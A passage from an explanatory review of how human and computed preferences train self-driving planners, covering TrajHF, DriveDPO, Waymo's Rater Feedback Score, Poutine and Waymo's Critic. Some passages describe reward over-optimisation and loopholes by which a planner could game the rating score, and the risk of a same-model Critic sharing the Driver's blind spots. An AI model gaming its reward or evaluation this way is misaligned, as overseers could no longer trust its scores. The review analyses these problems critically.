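Cao and colleagues also used the learned score to measure human preference. CTG improved on this measure from 13.2 to 3.7 (lower is better), but it had been trained to do so, and an over-optimised policy would show the same improvement. The researchers report no human ratings of the fine-tuned traffic, so it is unclear whether people would find it more realistic.

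The failure rate is better evidence because a program counts failures independently of the reward model. But such a program could also have supplied a reward for avoiding them. The experiment shows that the reward model learned to penalise crashes and off-road driving, but without a comparison against that simpler reward, it doesn't show that this required human judgement.

### Training a planner to be more aggressive

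Li and colleagues, who included researchers at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, wanted to give a planner a particular driving style. Their method, TrajHF, starts with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a path in small steps. They fine-tuned the model on driving they classed as "aggressive", such as overtaking a cyclist instead of following.

Most driving reveals little about style, so the researchers first had to find scenes that did. Because labeling by hand was too slow, they used takeovers, in which a human driver took control from the automated system. They sorted these into six classes, such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative", which helped them write rules or train models to find similar scenes in a much larger collection. People then checked random samples. The final dataset had 4,489 clips.

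For each scene, the planner generates eight paths. The reward is higher the closer a path is to the one the human driver took:

reward = −0.5 × average error along the path − 0.5 × error at its end

A path with an average error of 0.4 and a final error of 1.0 gets a reward of −0.7, while one with average and final errors of 1.2 and 3.0 gets −2.1. Training with GRPO makes the first path more likely relative to the second. An added imitation term encourages the planner to keep producing the paths it produced before fine-tuning, which protects its general driving ability.

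TrajHF keeps very little of RLHF. It has no learned reward model, and its reward uses no rankings, although the paper's introduction describes human feedback as rankings or annotations of trajectories. People influence training by choosing which recorded drives the planner should copy. The planner gets the highest possible reward by reproducing the human path exactly, so TrajHF is closer to imitation, carried out with reinforcement learning, than to RLHF. Unlike ordinary supervised fine-tuning, it scores complete paths that the planner generated itself.

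Human comparisons do appear in the evaluation. Five professional annotators looked at 199 clips on which the original planner had strayed far from the intended style. For each clip they chose between the original planner's path and a fine-tuned planner's path, or called them equal:

| Planner | Average error on ordinary drives | Average error on aggressive drives | Variety of paths on aggressive drives | Judged better than or equal to the original |
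|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.04 | 1.49 | 0.36 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.23 | 1.25 | 0.39 | 65.3% |
| TrajHF | 0.91 | 1.12 | 0.26 | 75.2% |

The last column counts ties as successes, so a planner that had not changed would score 100%. How often annotators preferred the original planner is more informative. They did so in about 25% of comparisons with TrajHF and 35% of comparisons with the supervised version. This favours TrajHF, but the annotators did not compare the two fine-tuned planners directly.

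TrajHF also lowered the planner's average error on ordinary drives, while supervised fine-tuning raised it. But TrajHF's sampled paths were less varied, and on aggressive drives the best of them was further from the human path than the original planner's best.

The experiment does not establish that passengers want aggressive driving, and Basu's students generally wanted defensive driving. Takeovers are a better guide to what passengers want than ordinary demonstrations, because the person is being driven when they object. But TrajHF uses takeovers mainly to find scenes, then rewards the planner for copying what the human driver did.

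### The NAVSIM score and preferences made from rules

The paper's best-known result is a score of 93.95 on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. The planner proposes a path for the next four seconds, and a simulator works out where it would lead if the other road users moved as they did in the recording. Each path gets a score of

no collision × stays on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

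The benchmark reports the average as a percentage. A path scores (4 + 5 + 2) / 12, or 92%, if it avoids at-fault collisions, stays on the road, makes 80% of the reference progress and is otherwise perfect. If it leaves the road, it scores zero.

The score of 93.95 shows little about human feedback, because Li and colleagues' planner did not train on Li Auto's recordings for this test and chose its answer from 100 sampled paths. The score is evidence that the planner's design and path selection work well. Recorded human driving scores 94.8, but the closeness of the two scores doesn't mean that the planner drives like a person. The planner does better than the human recordings on progress, 90.4 to 87.5, and worse at staying on the road.

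*DriveDPO* uses the NAVSIM score to create training preferences. Its planner chooses among 8,192 standard paths, which the researchers derived from human driving. It first learns from a mixture of the simulator's score and similarity to the recorded human path. In the second stage it samples 1,024 paths for a scene, and a program forms a pair:

- The preferred path has the highest combined score for safety and similarity to the human path.
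- The rejected path is the one closest to the human path among those that score below 0.3 in the simulator.

DPO then trains the planner on the pair. The rejected path is deliberately one that looks human but is unsafe, because imitation does not penalise this mistake.

The preferences therefore come from rules and recorded driving, without anyone comparing the two paths. This second stage, DPO, raised the NAVSIM score from 88.8 to 90.0. The choice of rejected path mattered, because pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring paths gave only 89.3. Similarity to human driving also helped. Before DPO, a planner trained on the rules alone scored 87.2 and one trained on imitation alone scored 82.5, both below the 88.8 reached with the two combined.

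Since the NAVSIM formula helped to create the preferences, a higher NAVSIM score is only weak evidence of better driving. On Bench2Drive, a second benchmark in which the simulation responds to the car's actions, *DriveDPO* successfully completed 30.6% of routes, against 30.0% for the best other method listed. Its comfort score was well below that of two of the other methods. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed formula can't capture every risk, and that their preferences are only as good as the rules and the simulator.

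*Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach. It uses simulator scores and similarity to the human path to sort paths into desirable and undesirable groups, so it doesn't need pairs. This fine-tuning raised the NAVSIM score from 88.3 to 89.6. Both projects use the word "preference" for a computed score, so they are closer to training on verifiable rewards than to RLHF.

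### Takeovers as preferences

A takeover can also serve as a comparison between two actions. If a person steers left when the car was about to continue straight, they have shown which action they prefer. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) bases a training method on this idea and tests it in MetaDrive, a driving simulator.

Once a second, the screen shows where the car will go over the next ten steps if it keeps doing what it is doing. Red dots warn of a collision, for example, and the person can take over with a game controller before it happens. The planner learns to imitate the person's actions. It also learns that the person's action was better than its own, both at the moment of the takeover and at the next four predicted positions. The loss for each of these comparisons is

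−log σ(β × log p(human action) − β × log p(planner's action))

where σ is the function that turns a gap between scores into a probability in the Bradley–Terry model. This resembles DPO but needs no copy of a starting model.

The extra comparisons teach the planner about dangerous positions that it never reached, because the person intervened in time. But the person did not judge those positions. Steering left may be right now and wrong four steps later, when the car would be closer to the obstacle. Cai and colleagues derive a bound on how much worse the planner can be than the person, which grows roughly as

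√(training error + label error) + mismatch in positions

Using more predicted positions makes the training data more like what the planner will encounter, which reduces the last term, but it also increases the label error. Four positions worked best in MetaDrive.

With real people supervising, the planner reached its destination in 76% of test drives after 10,000 training steps. People controlled the car for 2,900 of those steps, and the session took about 12 minutes. The best earlier method reached 46% and needed 4,900 human-controlled steps. A planner trained to imitate 20,000 steps of human driving, with no takeovers, never completed a test drive, although the human driver succeeded 95% of the time.

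This is a large gain for little human work. In further tests, with a neural network standing in for the person, the success rate was 81% for the full method, 42% for imitating the corrections alone and 4% for the preference loss alone. The two kinds of learning depend on each other. The method has no reward model, and its preferences are partly guesses about what the person would have done, but they start from a real human decision. Cai and colleagues assume that the person always knows the right correction, and they have not tested the method on a real vehicle.

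### Ethical decisions from two raters

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked whether preferences could teach a car what to do when a crash is unavoidable. They proposed a separate program that takes control when braking is not enough and either stays on course, swerves left or swerves right.

The researchers wrote 200 scenarios and turned each into 40 numbers, such as the car's speed, the number of passengers and the number of pedestrians in each direction. A codebook gave the correct answer for each scenario under two ethical theories. The utilitarian answer was the action with the fewest pedestrian casualties. The Kantian answer was always to stay on course. This was trivial to learn, and the researchers used it only to check that training worked. They have not installed the model in a car or a full driving simulator.

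Two people from a college population, neither with formal exposure to these theories, then chose the more ethically appropriate trajectory from each pair. A Bradley–Terry reward model learned from their choices. It supplied 70% of the reward, and fixed safety rules supplied the rest. PPO trained the program on the total.

Under the utilitarian codebook, the program gave the correct answer in 42.5% of test scenarios. When the researchers replaced human feedback with a reward from the scenarios, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They conclude that the raters favoured self-sacrifice and inaction over redirecting harm, and that the program learned this preference accurately.

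That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The program often swerved right but never left, even though left was the correct answer in half of the 200 scenarios. A moral preference for inaction would not normally explain this difference, so a failure in training seems at least as likely. In the researchers' training curves, the reward model's score levelled off while the true utilitarian score kept falling, which they describe as overfitting to noise in the preferences. They do not report how many comparisons the raters made or how often the raters agreed.

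Even a perfect reward model would have learned only what these two people preferred. Mbrice and colleagues accept this limit and do not claim that their findings apply to people in general. A larger sample would give a better estimate of public opinion, but people's answers might still depend on their role in the situation. They cite earlier work in which people favoured minimising casualties in principle but resisted it when they or their families were at risk. A passenger and a pedestrian could watch the same clip and reasonably choose differently, and a single Bradley–Terry score would hide that disagreement.

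Comparisons can therefore show what people prefer in such cases, but not whose preference should decide or whether the majority is right. Coyne requires a representative sample, and two raters chosen for their lack of training in ethics are far from one. The people a car might hit would have a strong claim to be included in the sample.

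## Human-rated trajectories and an automated critic at Waymo

The driving systems described so far ran in simulators or on recorded drives. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in more than a dozen US metropolitan areas. It has published human ratings of driving paths for other researchers to use, and it trains its own cars partly with an automated evaluator called the Critic. It has not said whether it uses such ratings to train the Critic.

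### Rating rare scenes

Most driving is uneventful, so a planner can do well on ordinary recordings without facing a hard decision. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) therefore assembled 4,021 recorded 20-second segments of rare situations. Programs searched Waymo's driving records using hand-written rules and a language model, and human reviewers then removed the ordinary scenes. In one sample of 6.4 million miles, the search kept about 0.1% of the driving and the reviewers kept about 30% of that, or 0.03% of the total. The segments fall into eleven categories, including construction zones, cyclists and debris.

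Trained raters then worked through each scene in four steps:

1. They watched the segment and picked the critical moment, the earliest point at which the problem shows on camera. The car has usually just begun to react, for example by braking.
2. A motion-prediction model generated up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds, and a program narrowed these to a varied selection, usually fewer than 12.
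3. The raters chose three paths, including at least one that they considered appropriate.
4. They gave each path a score from 0 to 10, starting at 10 and deducting points for faults.

| Fault | Points deducted |
|---|---|
| Safety, such as a collision or near miss | 2 |
| Breaking a traffic law | 2 |
| Reacting too late | 2 |
| Unnecessary or sudden braking | 1 |
| Inefficient progress, such as a needless lane change | 1 |

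A path that reacts late and makes a needless lane change gets 10 − 2 − 1 = 7. The best path in every scene scored at least 6, the minimum that Waymo considers safe and feasible.

Fixed deductions give raters a common scale, which Ziegler and colleagues' labelers lacked when they rated text from 1 to 10. But the deductions are crude. A near miss with no other fault gets 8, and so does a safe path that brakes too much and makes slow progress. Raters can deduct more when several faults occur together, so the scores of the worst paths depend on the raters' discretion. Xu and colleagues do not report how often two raters agreed.

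Raters could also skip ahead in the recording to see what other road users did next, which a planner cannot do. A path that slows for a pedestrian might look overcautious to a rater who knows that the pedestrian stayed on the kerb.

### The Rater Feedback Score

Three ratings per scene are enough to score any new plan, as long as it resembles one of the rated paths. The Rater Feedback Score compares the plan with each rated path at three and five seconds. A plan close enough to a rated path gets that path's rating, and a plan further away gets less:

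score = rating × 0.1^(e − 1) if e is above 1, and the full rating otherwise

Here e is the plan's error divided by the permitted error. The formula calculates this separately for sideways and lengthways errors and uses the larger result. For rated paths that start at 11 metres per second (about 25 mph) or faster, the limits are:

| Time | Permitted sideways error | Permitted lengthways error |
|---|---|---|
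| 3 seconds | 1.0 m | 4.0 m |
| 5 seconds | 1.8 m | 7.2 m |

The limits shrink at lower speeds, to half these values below 1.4 metres per second.

Suppose a path is rated 8, and a fast-moving car's plan matches it at three seconds but is 1.98 m to one side at five seconds. The plan scores 8 at three seconds. At five seconds, e is 1.98 / 1.8 = 1.1, so the score is 8 × 0.1^0.1, or about 6.35. The average is about 7.2. If the plan were 3.6 m to the side at five seconds, e would be 2, the second score would be 0.8 and the average would be 4.4.

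The plan can also get credit from another rated path. If a path rated 7 passes close enough to the plan at five seconds, the plan scores 7 there instead of 6.35. A planner's overall score is the average of its scores in the eleven categories.

No plan scores below 4. A plan gets 4 if it turns right when all three rated paths turn left, if it exactly follows a path rated 1, or if it is sensible but resembles none of the three. A score of 4 therefore doesn't distinguish a dangerous plan from one that nobody rated.

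It also makes rare disasters less visible in the average. A planner that scores 9 in nine scenes and 4 in a tenth, where it crashes, averages 8.5, the same as a planner that scores 8.5 every time. If the crash counted as 0, the first planner's average would be 8.1.

### Why distance from the recorded path is a poor substitute

Researchers often score a plan by its average distance from the path the recorded car took. Like imitation training, this can favour a dangerous plan that stays close to that path. It can also penalise a good plan, such as one that safely passes a stopped bus when the recorded car waited behind it. Raters might give that plan a 10, but it would end up far from the recorded path.

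Xu and colleagues found only a loose link between average error and rater score across 19 entries to Waymo's public competition. An entry called WayNet had one of the smallest average errors, 2.8 metres, but a lower rater score than most. Another entry, HMVLM, had a larger average error than many but one of the best rater scores.

The rule-based NAVSIM score has other weaknesses in rare scenes. Computing it requires the position of every obstacle, which is difficult to determine for a flock of birds. It also heavily penalises leaving the road, even when going partly off the road is a reasonable way to avoid an accident. Human ratings can account for both situations.

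Xu and colleagues checked the new score indirectly. They made three changes to a simple planner that should help it in rare scenes, such as adding more cameras, and its score rose from 7.14 to 7.39. This is reassuring, but asking people to rate the planner's own plans would have been a stronger test.

### Poutine and a reward that is also the measure

In *Poutine*, Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) used the Rater Feedback Score as a training reward. Poutine is a 3-billion-parameter model that reads camera images and writes the car's future path as text. It first learned by imitation from 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's rare scenes. The researchers then trained it with GRPO, which compares several outputs for the same input, using eight plans for each scene. They trained on 416 of the 479 scenes with public ratings and kept 63 for checking, though elsewhere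 the paper gives the training set as all 479.

Poutine scored 7.91 on Waymo's hidden test set before reinforcement learning and 7.99 after it. The gain of 0.08 is equivalent to avoiding one minor fault in every 12 or 13 scenes. The final model came first in the 2025 competition, but the earlier version also beat every other team's entry.

The test scenes were new and Waymo kept their ratings secret, so the model must have learned something general about where highly rated paths go rather than memorised the answers. But as with *DriveDPO* and the NAVSIM score, a higher score is only weak evidence of better driving when the planner trained on that score. Rowe and colleagues don't report fresh human ratings of Poutine's plans or a count of collisions in a simulator with responsive traffic, either of which would be better evidence.

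Xu and colleagues cite Poutine as evidence that reinforcement learning works best when the reward matches the evaluation. They contrast it with AutoVLA, which used distance from the recorded path as its reward and gained less. Matching the reward to the evaluation is good advice for winning the competition, but the comparison doesn't show that the reward is a good measure of driving, because both models were evaluated with the score that only Poutine trained on.

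### Loopholes in the score

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, identified two ways a planner could exploit the score:

- Only the positions at three and five seconds count, so the path between them can be implausible.
- The best-matching rated path determines the score, so a planner can learn to aim for whichever highly rated path is easiest to match.

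Their training reward also checks the plan at one, two and four seconds, and it replaces the best match with an average over the rated paths, weighted toward the higher-rated ones. They trained on 338 rated scenes and tested on 100 others using the standard score. The best result was 7.99 with the standard score as the reward and 8.21 with both changes. Adding the extra times alone gave 7.97, so most of the gain came from the averaging. But the standard score ignores positions at the added times, so this test could not show whether the path between three and five seconds had become more plausible.

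The researchers picked the point in training at which each model did best on the 100 test scenes, so all these results are somewhat optimistic. One variant was clearly over-optimised, as its score on the training scenes kept rising, to 8.16, while its score on the test scenes fell.

They also found that a lack of variety in its plans limited what a planner could learn from ratings. GRPO needs plans that differ in quality, but planners trained on one recorded path per scene tend to produce near-copies of it. For four such planners, the best of 128 plans per scene scored below the recorded path on average. When the researchers prompted their own planner with eight different manoeuvres, such as braking or changing lane, the best of 128 averaged 9.14. But picking the best plan requires the human ratings, which a car on the road does not have.

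The recorded paths score 8.13, and some planners now score higher. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reports 8.30 on 358 of the rated scenes. This does not mean that the planner drives better than a person, because some of the recordings show Waymo's own software driving, and a recorded path can lose points just for being too far from the three rated ones. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) combines the rater score with a penalty for distance errors in its training reward, which should discourage plans that exploit the score by straying far from real driving.

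A more basic limit is that the Rater Feedback Score judges a single plan against a recording, so the planner never has to act from the position its plan would have led to. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, note that distance errors on recorded drives often fail to measure how well a planner recovers from its own mistakes, and the score has the same limit. Xu and colleagues accepted this because realistic simulation of cameras and other sensors takes too many resources.

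### Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic

Waymo does use responsive simulation for its own cars. It described its system in two posts, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* in December 2025 and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* in August 2026. The system has a Driver that plans the car's path, a Simulator that creates traffic that reacts to the car, and a Critic that judges the driving. Waymo builds all three by adapting one large model to each job, then training smaller, faster models to reproduce the results.

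Reinforcement learning takes place in simulation, where the Driver receives rewards and penalties for its actions. The Critic checks for unsafe or illegal driving, and for uncomfortable driving such as harsh braking.

A second loop starts from driving on real roads:

1. The Critic flags poor driving in the records of Waymo's driverless trips.
2. Waymo generates better alternatives and trains the Driver on them.
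3. Waymo tests the new Driver in the Simulator, and the Critic checks whether the fault has gone.
4. Waymo releases the new version only if a safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

A separate validation layer in the car checks every path the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that fail. It runs while the car is driving, whereas the Critic is used in training and testing.

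Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the Driver would risk "grading its own homework". The Critic reduces that risk but can't remove it, because the Driver and the Critic come from the same underlying model and may share blind spots. OpenAI's code reviewer has a similar weakness when it checks code written by the same model.

### What Waymo discloses about human judgement

Unlike CriticGPT, which was built to help a person judge, Waymo's Critic makes most judgments on its own so that engineers can concentrate on the hardest cases. Riders and local communities also report problems, and experts help decide whether a new version is ready for the road.

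Waymo does not say whether people rated or compared driving to train the Critic. If they did, Waymo hasn't said who they were, what instructions they followed or how often the Critic agrees with them. It also doesn't explain how it turns the Critic's findings into a reward, or how it weighs harsh braking against slow progress. The December post mentions "verifiable feedback signals", so part of the reward may come from checks on things like collisions. It is unclear how much of this training counts as RLHF.

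The posts also serve a commercial purpose. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* reports that the company published the August post to counter the idea that better AI offers a quick route to safe driverless cars. The safety standards Waymo recommends favour a company with its head start.

### Preferences inferred from recorded traffic

In *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback*, Waymo researchers Tian and Goel (2025) tried to make simulated traffic more realistic, as TrafficRLHF did, but without collecting human preferences for the training data. To estimate how long human labeling would take, they had five people rank 500 pairs of simulations. A ranking took an average of 0.7 seconds with one road user in the scene and 42 seconds with 80. At those speeds, one person would have needed about 633 days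 to label the training data.

The researchers used recorded drives instead. For each recorded scene, a small traffic model generated 64 simulations, and a program ranked them by similarity to what had happened. The 16 most similar became the preferred examples and the 16 least similar became the rejected ones. The researchers then trained the model on these pairs with a method closely related to DPO.

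The program compared five features, with collisions weighted most heavily, followed by distance from the road edge, clearance from others, control effort and speed. It matched moments in the simulation to moments in the recording by these features instead of by clock time. A simulated car that brakes half a second later than the real one can therefore still count as similar.

| Method | Realism score |
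|---|---|
| Original model | 0.721 |
| Rankings by the five features | 0.739 |
| Rankings by distance from the recorded paths | 0.714 |
| Recorded scene preferred to every simulation | 0.720 |

The last row is relevant to TrafficRLHF, which treated the recorded scene as preferred whenever a labeler rejected all the simulations. Tian and Goel trained a separate model to distinguish recorded traffic from simulated traffic, and it learned to rely on smoothness. It gave one simulation, in which vehicles moved smoothly but not like human drivers, an 88% chance of being preferred. A more human-like simulation with zigzag paths got only 19%.

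Over-optimisation appeared here too. With an average of one ranking for every two training scenes, the model moved away from its starting point and became less realistic. More rankings improved the result for the same amount of movement, but the result eventually worsened as the model moved further.

The method needs no new human labels, but people did much of the recorded driving, and the researchers chose the features and their weights. Because "preferred" means similar to the recording, the method is closer to imitation than to RLHF. The realism score uses the same features as the rankings, so the gain is partly an improvement on what the training rewarded. Tian and Goel report no human ratings of the improved traffic, and Waymo does not say in its posts whether its Simulator uses the method.

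### Safety figures and the freeway suspension

Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers on city streets. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo estimates that they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). This implies roughly 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. Waymo's earlier analysis, *From the road* (2026), found 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, counting crashes regardless of fault.

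TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports similar results from an independent study. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

These results apply less to freeways, because Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets and opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports that the company had 13 incidents involving construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May 2026. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May and later began restoring them in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

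On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure on Route 101. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the department acted because such incidents had continued despite the earlier fixes. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that one car had also tried to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets but kept its cars running on surface streets.

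Waymo's low crash rate can't be attributed to the Critic alone. The cars also rely on lidar and radar, detailed maps, the validation layer and the company's decisions about where to operate, any of which could prevent a crash.

The suspension also doesn't show that the Critic failed. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that in some of the spring incidents the software had given priority to avoiding other hazards, and in others it had not properly recognised the construction zone. A reward that gave closures too little weight could cause the first kind of error, while the second looks more like a perception problem. The incidents may have recurred in November because the Critic wrongly approved the earlier fix, or because the retraining didn't work even though the Critic had flagged the fault correctly. The validation layer also allowed the cars to enter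 the zones. To isolate the Critic's effect, Waymo would have to compare two otherwise identical Drivers, one trained with the Critic's signals and one without, and neither of its posts reports such a test.
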